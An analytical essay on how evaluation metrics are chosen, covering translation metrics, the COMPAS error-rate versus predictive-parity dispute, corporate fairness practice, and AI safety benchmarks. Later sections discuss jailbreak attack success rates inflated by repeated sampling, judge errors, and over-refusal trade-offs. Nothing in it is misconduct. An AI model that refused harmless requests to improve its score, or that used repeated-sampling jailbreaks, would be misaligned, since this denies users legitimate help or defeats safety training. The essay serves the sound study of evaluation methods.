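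Convention is a weaker excuse for choosing a metric in a competition than in translation, because the organisers score every team with the same metric and can compare the teams whichever one they choose. Their choice also affects the ranking. In a 2017 competition on classifying the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall, the share of correct answers in each category averaged across the categories. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy of the top eight and performed much more evenly across categories than either of the two joint winners. Opitz considers macro recall a legitimate choice, but thinks one could also make a case for the fifth-placed system.

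Even researchers who followed convention and chose the same metric didn't always calculate it the same way. SemEval organisers used macro F1 most often, but two formulas go by that name, and their results can differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 24% of the papers printed a formula. One team in 2023 developed its system with one formula and later found out that the organisers had used the other.

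### The case for a common flawed metric

BLEU's defenders can reply that a fast metric lets researchers test far more ideas. Suppose a team has 100 possible changes to its system, of which 50 would improve it and 50 would harm it by the same amount. If BLEU judges 70% of each kind correctly, the team keeps 35 good changes and 15 bad ones, a net gain of 20. If the team instead used perfect human evaluation but could test only four changes in the same time, it would keep two good ones on average, a net gain of only 2.

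The history of machine learning offers some support for this. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because researchers reused public test data in ways that statisticians warned against and still made progress. Church and Hestness worry that the field is sliding into "mindless metrics", but they agree that it is better off with evaluation than it was without. A common metric also lets a little-known group show that its method works.

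The arithmetic holds only if BLEU's mistakes are spread across all kinds of ideas, good and bad. If BLEU consistently underrates one approach, more testing moves the field further from it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, argue that something similar happened across AI. As Eriksson and colleagues summarise their argument, benchmarks suited deep learning because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power, and this partly explains why several other methods faded after about 2014. When only a record score earns a prestigious publication, refining a proven method is the safest choice. Deep learning may also have won because it worked better, and researchers can't tell from benchmark scores alone which explanation is right.

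Church and Hestness report an observation by Jack Godfrey, a speech researcher, that systems performed much better on standard academic tests than on the tasks that mattered to government and industry. Funding agencies responded by paying for work on unfamiliar languages and languages with little data. A team can improve quickly on an automatic metric, but someone still has to check occasionally, with people and real tasks, that the improvement carries over.

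## Error rates and predictive value in the COMPAS dispute

Translation researchers could check BLEU against human judges because they largely agreed that a good translation is one people rate highly. Journalists and a software company had no such standard in 2016, when they disagreed about whether a score used in American courts was biased against black defendants. Like Pearson and Yule, the two sides correctly calculated different statistics from the same fourfold tables.

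### The accusation and the defence

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of scores that estimate, among other things, how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Officials use the scores to help decide whom to release before trial, and in some places to help set sentences. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sold COMPAS. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the article that started the dispute, reported that the scores came from 137 questions that defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records, and that the company kept the exact calculation secret. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* later objected that most of the 137 items concern a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score.

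The news organisation ProPublica published its investigation in May 2016 and explained the method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016). The journalists obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, kept only the pretrial scores, and matched them to later criminal records. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, which was the outcome the score predicted according to Northpointe's own guide. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated everything above 4 (the company's "medium" and "high" bands) as higher risk.

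| Defendants | Labelled low risk | Labelled higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, not rearrested | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, rearrested | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, rearrested | 461 | 505 | 966 |

ProPublica compared the score's error rates for black and white defendants. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of people not rearrested whom the score had labelled higher risk, was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate (FNR), the share of rearrested people whom the score had labelled low risk, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. The score's errors therefore tended to disadvantage black defendants and favour white ones.

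Northpointe replied with a 37-page paper that, according to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, demonstrated "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that the positive predictive value (PPV), called precision in the chatbot example, is the same for each group. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 1,369 of 2,174 black defendants (63%) and 505 of 854 white defendants (59%) were rearrested, so the label meant about the same thing for both groups. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, the company dismissed the error rates as having "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". Presumably it meant that a judge sees a defendant's label but can't know whether the defendant will reoffend, and so can't tell which error rate applies.

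Older figures also supported the company's position. Its validation study had looked at pairs of defendants in which only one reoffended, and measured how often that defendant had the higher score. The result was 69% for white defendants and 67% for black defendants. ProPublica found lower rates in Broward County that were almost equal for the two groups, at 62.5% and 62.3%.

These percentages are easy to mix up. Among defendants who were not rearrested, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had been labeled higher risk. ProPublica's reply to Northpointe instead described these figures as the shares of higher-risk defendants who were misclassified. Among defendants labeled higher risk, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants were not rearrested, and Northpointe based its argument on these figures.

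### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' figures are linked by a simple identity. Take a group of *N* people, a share *p* of whom reoffend. There are *pN* reoffenders, and the score labels a share 1 − FNR of them higher risk, so the number of correct higher-risk labels is *pN*(1 − FNR). There are (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't reoffend, so the number of wrong higher-risk labels is (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR. By the definition of predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every correct one. Therefore:

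(1 − *p*) × FPR = [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × *p* × (1 − FNR)

Dividing both sides by 1 − *p* gives:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In Broward County, *p* was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The published counts give these values:

| Defendants | *p*/(1 − *p*) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |

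The difficulty comes from the different reoffending rates in the first column. If the score had the same predictive value for both groups (61%, the figure for all defendants) and missed the same share of reoffenders in each (37%), the false positive rate would still be 42% for black defendants and 26% for white ones. The actual gap was wider because the score also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders (72%) than of white ones (52%).

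When two groups have equal predictive values but different reoffending rates *p*, at least one of the two error rates must differ between them, and a designer can choose which. To lower the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level without changing their predictive value, the score would have to miss 62% of black reoffenders, compared with 48% of white reoffenders. If black defendants instead had the same two error rates as white defendants, predictive value would rise to 70% for black defendants and stay at 59% for white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a black defendant more harshly than a white defendant with the same label.

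The result doesn't depend on the journalists' choice of cutoff. Some critics thought 4 was too low and suggested 7, but Chouldechova found that the error rates were still far apart at 7. A high cutoff also makes most sense when missing a reoffender is not much worse than wrongly labelling someone as likely to reoffend. She cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad. This ratio corresponds to *c* in the chatbot example.

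In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about three conditions on scores that are probabilities rather than labels. The first, calibration within groups, requires that 30% of the people in each group who get a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires the average score of reoffenders to be the same in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who don't reoffend.

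The proof can be sketched in a few lines. Let *x* be the average score of people who don't reoffend and *y* the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its share of reoffenders:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, so (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*)

Unless *x* is 0, this means that (1 − *y*)/*x* equals (1 − *p*)/*p*. The right-hand side is 0.94 for the black defendants in Broward County and 1.54 for the white ones, so the two groups can't share the same *x* and *y*. A score can meet all three conditions in only two cases. One is perfect prediction, where everyone who reoffends scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The other is when both groups reoffend at the same rate, because a score can then meet the conditions by, for example, giving everyone that rate. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions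 only when the situation is close to one of these two cases. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so a human estimating probabilities would face the same conflict as the software.

### What the arithmetic leaves open

Northpointe had argued that unbiased scoring naturally produces unequal error rates when groups have different distributions of scores. The identity largely supports that claim, but only if one already judges bias by predictive value. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one definition of fairness over another. Chouldechova called fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and asked what harm the unequal errors would do.

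Her answer depends on what happens to people with a higher-risk label, so the best metric for one use of a score can be the wrong one for another. Suppose the label adds 12 months to a sentence. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, black defendants would serve 5.4 extra months on average and white defendants 2.8. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help. If the label brought a place in a treatment programme, false negatives would be more worrying, and white defendants would miss out more often.

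Northpointe also accused the journalists of ignoring the difference in rearrest rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* denied this. In a regression that controlled for prior crimes, age, gender and later rearrest, black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk score. The regression left out other factors that the formula used, such as education and employment. These could explain some of the gap, though many people would object to a court considering them.

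Both sides' figures also rest on arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in *p* comes from policing, and equal predictive value would only show that the score predicts arrests equally well for both groups. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also found that a mistake in assembling the dataset had inflated the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake hardly changes the error rates but lowers predictive value. If the error rates stay as published, the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested falls from 61% to about 52%.

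### Interests on both sides

Northpointe probably chose predictive value because it was selling the score. Its customers were courts and other agencies that wanted to know how far they could rely on a label, which is what predictive value measures. ProPublica explained its own choice by writing that things look very different from the perspective of defendants, particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

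A commercial interest explains the choice only if Northpointe would have chosen differently without it, and there are reasons to doubt that. Its validation study had compared predictive accuracy by race years before anyone accused the company of bias. The researchers Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, who didn't sell COMPAS, also defended it by a similar standard. They argued that the right test was calibration and found that COMPAS passed. Chouldechova notes that calibration was already a widely accepted standard of fairness in educational and psychological testing. Someone without any financial interest could have chosen it because they were trained in that tradition.

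Flores and colleagues, however, had some stake in the dispute. Lowenkamp worked for the probation office of the federal courts' administration, which had developed its own risk score, and he had co-written a study that found no racial bias in that score. A general verdict against risk scores would have affected his work too. Academics less involved with risk scores were less one-sided. Kleinberg and colleagues considered calibration clearly crucial but thought it might still be important to know when a score fails the other two conditions, while Chouldechova concentrated on the harm that unequal errors could do.

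The symmetry principle requires the same scrutiny of ProPublica. Its journalists had a professional interest in the metric that showed a gap, because finding the score equally predictive for both races would have made a much weaker story. But they published the predictive values in the same document as the error rates. They also took their method from an earlier study, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army's correctional programme found in 2006 that another risk score had wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white people.

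Profit and publicity therefore do more to explain why the argument was so vigorous than why each side chose its metric. They help explain why Northpointe called the error rates useless when it could have published them beside its own figures, and why ProPublica put them in its headline findings. Each side's choice of metric depended more on whose decision it had in mind. That is still an explanation based on interests, close to MacKenzie's narrower claim about Pearson, because an organisation's customers or readers influence the questions it asks. The evidence is thin, though, because only a handful of independent experts took part, and those with strong views were probably the most likely to write.

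The epistemic account explains this dispute poorly in one respect. Both sides chose their metrics before the proofs appeared, so the proofs can't explain those choices. The proofs settled the mathematics, but people still didn't agree on a single metric, as one would expect if the remaining disagreement was about how much each kind of mistake matters.

### How company teams choose

Most fairness metrics never become the subject of a public dispute, because teams inside companies choose them. In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) studied how these teams choose, working with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, then led workshops in which seven of the teams planned how to measure their system's performance separately for different demographic groups. The products included chatbots,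 text prediction and fraud detection.

A few teams found the choice of metric easy because their field had a standard one, such as the share of wrong words in speech recognition. Most had no standard and needed long discussions. A manager on a text prediction team said the company judged features by how often people accepted the suggestions, but this didn't show whether the suggestions did any good. Her team invented new metrics for the quality of the output and the severity of failures. Other teams also created new metrics, then couldn't agree whether to use them.

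The clearest example of business pressure came from the fraud detection team. Fraud specialists wanted a strict model, while the commercial side didn't want to flag nearly every client. One team member said the disagreement "came close to becoming a literal fight", and that the team gave in to the commercial point of view. The team's technical manager said "the customer defines what is the best metric", and the customers were the companies that ran money-transfer platforms. The people whose payments the system might wrongly block took no part in the discussion. They were in much the same position as the defendants in ProPublica's analysis.

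A lack of data also limited the choice. Teams can't compare error rates by race without knowing people's race, and privacy rules often kept them from collecting that information. Some considered asking colleagues to volunteer it, but one participant pointed out that this would only cover people who "type like us, talk like us". When teams decided which groups to examine first, they considered how severe the harm might be, how easily they could get data or fix a problem, whether a failure might go viral, and which markets mattered most to the business. Three of the seven teams mentioned ease of fixing. One participant gave the example of British English, though a language product is more likely to fail other groups of speakers.

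This is better evidence of motives than a published justification, since the participants were anonymous and some of what they said embarrassed their employers. But Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about fairness, so their participants probably cared about it more than most. The workshops also recorded what teams planned while a researcher guided them, and no team had continued the discussion on its own between sessions.

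Later interviews suggest that many practitioners don't reach the point of choosing between error rates and predictive value. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people whose projects covered 23 countries. Twelve defined fairness mainly by the quality of the data, such as whether it represented every group, and ten by how the model behaved. One said that a model for a Covid-19 dataset was fair if its accuracy was above 80%, which doesn't measure differences between groups. Another knew how to compare false positive rates but also listed an ordinary performance score as a fairness metric. Teams often gave fairness a lower priority than performance, deadlines and missing features. The incentive account could explain these findings, but so could a lack of training, as with the psychologists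 who couldn't calculate confidence intervals.

A fairness team could resist such pressure more easily if it had the power to stop a release. In the companies that Madaio and colleagues studied, release did not appear to depend on the evaluations. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) is an interview study of fair lending programmes, which it describes as the longest-running algorithmic fairness programmes. Its questions include whether fairness staff act as "guides, gates, or partners" and whom they report to.

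The law could also choose the metric for companies, but it often leaves the metric open. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), which is about hiring software, the European Union's AI Act requires companies to look for bias but does not specify a metric. New York City does specify one, a comparison of the rates at which a tool selects people from each group. COMPAS would fail by that standard because it labelled 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants higher risk. Chouldechova thought equal selection rates made sense for jobs or university admissions but were hard to justify for predicting crime. The New York rule gives employers a number that outsiders can check, as the outside-pressure account would predict, though a tool could pass and still discriminate in other ways.

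People outside the field may prefer different metrics. *I think this is fair* (2025) let participants choose among eight fairness metrics or define their own. They most often chose counterfactual fairness (31 times), which requires that a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. Custom definitions came second, with 28 choices, and equal opportunity, which requires the same false negative rate in each group, came third with 20. Experts more often use comparisons between whole groups, such as selection rates, which are easier to calculate and already common in legal compliance. Counterfactual fairness is much harder to measure because nobody can observe how the same defendant would have scored if they had lived their life as a member of another race.

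## Refusal rates and attack success rates for harmful requests

Both sides in the COMPAS dispute could count the score's mistakes because Florida's records showed who had been rearrested. AI developers rarely learn what users did with a chatbot's answers, so they give the model test requests and count how often it provides help that it shouldn't. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts to obtain a forbidden output that succeed. These attempts often include jailbreaks, which try to get around a model's safety training. Both rates measure whether a model will give harmful help, while the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies concern whether it could.

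### Five choices behind one percentage

A developer has to choose a set of prompts, a rule for what counts as harmful help, a judge to apply the rule, a number of attempts per prompt and a way of averaging the results. Having people judge every answer is slow, so developers often use another language model as the judge.

The last two choices can greatly affect the ASR. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of failing on each attempt at any prompt, while model B always fails on 2% of the prompts and never on the rest. With one attempt per prompt, both have an ASR of 2%. Now suppose the developer makes 100 attempts per prompt and counts a prompt as a failure if any attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success grows as it did for repeated tests of a useless drug, and model A's ASR rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Model B's ASR stays at 2%, because more attempts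 don't change its result on any prompt. The table adds a model C that always fails on 3% of prompts.

| Attempts per prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% | 3% |

Model A scores better than model C with one attempt but worse with two. If the developer instead averaged over all responses, A would score 2% however many attempts the developer made. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that the common version of the ASR is a fraction of goals, not of responses, so it can rise steeply even when no single attempt becomes more effective.

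One attempt is a reasonable test of what happens when people ask once and give up, while 100 attempts are closer to what a persistent attacker would get. Even the results at 100 attempts don't establish that B is safer than A, because the 2% of prompts on which B always fails could be the most dangerous ones.

### When two rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. It sets out two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities the two rates estimate must be comparable. Two-year survival under a new medical treatment, for example, isn't comparable with three-year survival under an old one. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately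 estimate its quantity.

Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, in which the newer one scored 89% and the older one 31%. The researchers sampled 392 responses per prompt for the newer method and used the most promising one, but took only one response for the older method. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts, so the newer method could have scored higher without being any better.

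Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate methods work better than repeating the same prompt. An earlier study had tried 17 methods on several models, with about 50 attempts per prompt. The best method scored 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study, and most scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same model each unaltered prompt 50 times, at a setting that varies its answers more, and got 83%. They used a different judge, so the five-point gap means little, but the result suggests that much of the reported success came from the number of attempts.

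Measurement validity can fail because of the prompts, since a high attack success rate is little evidence about safety if the requests aren't clearly harmful. The 160 prompts written for the same earlier study were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. Some were requests for tips on using adult dating apps or for an explanation of how adult website subscriptions work, which no reasonable reading of those policies forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if a model complied, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless.

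The judge can also distort a comparison, in much the same way that unequal error rates did in the COMPAS case. Let α be the true share of harmful responses. If the judge recognises a share TPR of these and wrongly flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected result is:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose half of the responses from each of two models are harmful, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge's TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16% on the first model, the measured ASR is 46%. If its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30% on the second, the measured ASR is 60%. The second model appears much less safe, even though the models are equally safe and the judge is equally accurate on both. Researchers encountered a similar problem with Claude 2.1, which had a distinctive safe way of responding that their judges often mistook for harmful compliance,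 something they rarely saw with other models.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* warns that selecting among responses from repeated attempts can amplify a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless response with an independent 1% probability, a perfectly safe model would get an ASR of about 60% with 90 attempts per prompt. In practice, the effect should be smaller because the errors are probably not independent. A judge that misclassifies one response may also misclassify similar ones.

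These problems make it risky to compare figures that two companies published separately, unless both disclose their prompts, judges and number of attempts. The problems matter less when testers only want examples of what can go wrong, since a single harmful response proves that a model can produce one.

### Wrongful refusals

A model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of 0%. To detect this, developers also need to measure how often the model wrongly refuses a second set of prompts that are harmless but may look suspicious.

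The two rates are hard to combine because most real requests are harmless. Suppose again that 10 of the company's 1,000 requests are harmful. A strict model that answers 1% of the harmful requests and refuses 10% of the harmless ones gives, on average, 0.1 harmful answers and 99 wrongful refusals. A lenient model that answers 5% of the harmful requests and refuses 1% of the harmless ones gives 0.5 harmful answers and about 10 wrongful refusals. The strict model is better only if a harmful answer is more than about 220 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That might well be true if the answer helps someone build a biological weapon, but it is hardly true if it helps them write an insulting joke.

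A published benchmark may measure whether a system avoids harm but not whether it is useful. MLCommons, an industry consortium whose AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots on safety, concedes in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could avoid hazardous behaviour while producing nothing useful, but believes such a system would be an outlier. That is probably right for a chatbot that refuses everything, since nobody would buy it, but a developer could still raise a useful model's grade by making it somewhat more cautious.

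### From refusals to safe completions

In 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), its paper on the change, describes the older approach as training the model to judge whether the user's intent was harmful, then either comply or refuse. This works badly for dual-use requests, which people make for both innocent and harmful purposes. For example, a parent and a poisoner could both ask which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. With only those choices, the model must either refuse the parent or help the poisoner. A safe completion would name the products to keep apart and leave out anything that mainly helps someone cause harm.

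OpenAI's training penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as suggesting a safer alternative. According to the paper, GPT-5, trained this way, did better than the older o3 on dual-use prompts, had less severe failures, and was substantially more helpful. GPT-5 was also the more capable model, so this comparison alone could be criticised as safetywashing, or presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety. But OpenAI also reports similar results from controlled experiments.

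The new goal required a metric based on whether the output is dangerous. The careful answer about cleaning products passes on that metric, but it would fail if a judge counted refusals, because the model didn't refuse.

OpenAI documents a good technical reason for the change. It also partly documents the commercial benefit, since the paper lists a better user experience among the advantages. But it is an inference that OpenAI made the change because refusals annoy paying customers. AILuminate, which MLCommons had released several months earlier, already instructed its human raters to judge the response and not the prompt, which suggests that OpenAI could have reached the same view without that motive. A better test of the commercial explanation would be a case where judging outputs made a model less helpful, for instance because harmless-looking requests produced dangerous answers. If OpenAI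 applied the metric just as firmly there, commercial interest would explain less.

### How MLCommons set the AILuminate grades

A third party can produce comparable figures by testing every company's model with the same prompts and the same judge, as MLCommons does with its AILuminate benchmark. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe MLCommons as a non-profit whose board balances academia, small companies and large ones. MLCommons developed the benchmark with support from the AI Verify Foundation, another non-profit, in a working group that anyone could join. The participants, mostly researchers and engineers, settled design questions such as the list of hazards by consensus. The paper's co-authors include employees of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Intel, many academics, and one member of the European Commission's AI Office, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. One of the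 three chairs works for Google and the other two work for universities.

Version 1.0 covers 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unqualified financial advice. Three contractors wrote most of the prompts, and MLCommons keeps the 12,000 in the official test secret so that developers can't train on them. The prompts imitate naive and moderately knowledgeable users, but not expert attackers. Several language models jointly label each response "violating" or "nonviolating". MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses, because a developer could otherwise install them as a filter and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

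The share of violating responses then determines the grade, mostly by comparison with a reference system. The grade bands are similar to those in a 2024 trial version but have friendlier names.

| Violating responses, version 1.0 | Grade in version 1.0 | Nearest grade in the 2024 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of all responses | Excellent | Low risk |
| Up to half the reference rate | Very Good | Moderate-low risk |
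| 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | Good | Moderate risk |
| 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | Fair | Moderate-high risk |
| 3 times the reference rate or more | Poor | High risk |

MLCommons sets the reference rate at the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, so at least two such models get a "Good" or better. As small models improve, the reference rate should fall, so a system could lose its grade without having changed.

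*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) explains why the working group chose this grading system. The group considered dozens of proposals of three types. Absolute cutoffs would be standardised and easy to understand, but there was too little evidence about the safety of generative AI to set them. Ranking AI systems against one another would be easy, but would penalise a safe system that ranked low. A reference model would show what was achievable and let the cutoffs vary between hazards. The group combined a reference model with one absolute cutoff, for the top grade.

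The reference rates were fairly high. A report card for Claude 3.5 Haiku, in MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, sets the grade boundaries for prompts about chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons at 12.2%, 36.6% and 73.2%. These are half, one and a half and three times a reference rate of 24.4%. A system could therefore give violating responses to nearly one in eight of these prompts and be rated "Very Good", or to more than one in three and be rated "Good". MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a Chinese-language trial, had a higher reference rate for weapons prompts, so "Very Good" extended to 29.8%. A system with 20% violating responses on these prompts would be "Good" on the English scale and "Very Good" on the Chinese one. No system could be rated "Poor" on them in the Chinese trial,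 because three times the reference rate was well over 100%.

An absolute standard would have produced much harsher grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded 12 of 15 systems "Good" or better and none "Excellent", the only grade with an absolute target. When the working group explained absolute cutoffs in 2024, it gave the example of labeling a system "High risk" if 25% or more of its responses were unsafe. By that standard, the English reference system would have narrowly avoided "High risk" on weapons prompts, and some systems that could be graded "Good" would have been "High risk". The group didn't propose that cutoff for the later version, which used different prompts and judges.

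### What judge error does to the grades

The best technical argument for relative grades is that the judge makes mistakes. In the 2024 trial, the judge was LlamaGuard, a safety filter made by Meta. Human raters checked 660 responses it had flagged as unsafe and found that 302 were not. They also checked 660 it had passed and found that 88 were unsafe. LlamaGuard had flagged 4.8% of all 560,170 responses. After weighting the raters' results to match that share, the working group estimated LlamaGuard's accuracy at about 85% and considered this sufficient.

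Accuracy is misleading here for the same reason as in the first chatbot example. With the same weighting, about 15% of all responses were unsafe, and LlamaGuard caught only about a sixth of them. A judge that never flagged anything would also have been about 85% accurate. The human sample probably overrepresented the less safe models, so LlamaGuard may have missed fewer unsafe responses than these figures suggest, but its accuracy gave little reason to trust it.

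For version 1.0, the developers adjusted the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless responses. This makes "Excellent" very hard to reach. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless response in 500, a perfectly safe system gets a measured violation rate of 0.2% and misses the 0.1% target.

Relative grades don't remove this problem, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that they largely avoid it because the judge is biased against the reference system too. Suppose a judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. If the true violation rates are 1% for a system and 4% for the reference, the system has a quarter of the reference's violations and should be graded "Very Good". The measured rates would be about 5.9% and 8.6%, a ratio of 0.69, so it would be graded "Good" instead. A system with a true rate of 12%, three times the reference's,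 should be graded "Poor", but its measured rate would be 15.8% and its grade would be "Fair". False alarms therefore move the grades of both safe and unsafe systems towards the middle.

### Whose interests the grades serve

MLCommons's Peter Mattson said he wanted grades "that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with" (AIwire, *Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). This is a sensible reason to use grades instead of percentages, but not to define them relative to other models. MLCommons itself considered absolute cutoffs easier to understand, and a buyer who reads "Very Good" is unlikely to guess that it means half as many violations as a small downloadable model. MLCommons's own FAQ describes "Good" inconsistently, as a competitive level of safety in one answer and the minimum acceptable level in the next.

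The interest account explains more of this. Two of the 2024 requirements for the grading system were that good scores should be achievable for model providers and that the benchmark should encourage wide participation. A scale on which every well-known chatbot failed would have met neither requirement. MLCommons also lets companies publicise their grades, and "Good" is much better advertising than "Moderate risk". It is only an inference, though, that companies' interest in publicity influenced the new names. Achievable grades also have a legitimate purpose, since developers may ignore a target they have no hope of reaching.

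Companies had some say in which results MLCommons published. For version 1.0, MLCommons worked with them to decide which of their models to test, and offered its sponsors the option of being included. In its French results, also titled *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, it lists eligible models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA that were left out because the companies had prohibited benchmarking or asked to be excluded. An NVIDIA employee is the first author of the AILuminate paper. MLCommons responds to concerns about conflicts of interest by pointing to its directors' legal duties, its open process and its use of outside prompt writers. These safeguards do more to protect the test than the published list, because a company that expects a bad grade can still keep it from being published.

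MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a later test of resistance to jailbreaks, avoided the problem by reporting results for 39 systems without naming them. Under attack, 35 got a lower grade than on ordinary hazardous prompts, and none got better than "Good". Anonymity probably made it easier to publish such poor results, but buyers can't use them to choose a system.

### The habit of counting violations

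AILuminate and most similar tests start from an approach that comes from content moderation. Moderators at a social media company decide whether each post breaks a written policy, and the company can then report the share of posts that did. People used to this work would naturally test a chatbot the same way, by writing a policy and counting the responses that violate it.

The connection to content moderation is fairly well documented for AILuminate. MLCommons says that the industry's "operational Trust & Safety" work, which includes content moderation, informed its prompts. For the 2024 trial, the working group considered Perspective, a tool widely used in content moderation, before choosing LlamaGuard. It considered several more moderation models for version 1.0, and "violating" is a term that moderators use. But the practice of counting violations has other sources too. Security researchers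 also count successful attacks, and yes-or-no labels are cheap to collect and fairly reliable. In the 2024 trial, all three human raters agreed on 85% of the responses.

A violation rate is more meaningful in content moderation than in a benchmark. If 0.1% of the posts people see break the rules, that figure measures users' exposure to violations. A chatbot's 5% violation rate on test prompts depends on which prompts the testers wrote, and real users may make such requests anywhere from once in ten to once in ten million.

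Counting policy violations also doesn't measure harm directly. Under AILuminate's rules, raters check medical, legal and financial advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so dangerously wrong advice can pass if it has a disclaimer, while correct advice without one is a violation. The overall grade pools all responses, and each hazard has the same number of prompts, so tax advice without a disclaimer counts as much as help with a nerve agent. The 2024 trial used a more cautious rule, under which a system's overall grade was its lowest grade for any hazard.

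### The case for measuring risk

Engineers who work on aircraft or chemical plants usually define risk by both the likelihood of an accident and its severity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that few take a similar approach. Binary outcomes, such as harmful or harmless, were the main or only metric in 79% of the benchmarks. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of these gave a principled justification for the levels. The review also found that 81% tested only for predefined risks, and 68% relied on single exchanges, although people often have long conversations with chatbots.

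Yu and colleagues want researchers to multiply the severity of each failure by its likelihood in real use. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests for hateful jokes and 10 for help with a weapon every month. Model X fails on 10% of the jokes and 1% of the weapons requests, and model Y does the reverse. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, both fail on 5.5% of prompts. Now let a hateful joke do 1 unit of harm and help with a weapon *s* units. The expected monthly harm is:

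model X: 100 + 0.1*s*

model Y: 10 + *s*

If *s* is 1,000, X does 200 units of harm and Y does 1,010, about five times as much, although their scores are identical. X is safer whenever *s* is above 100.

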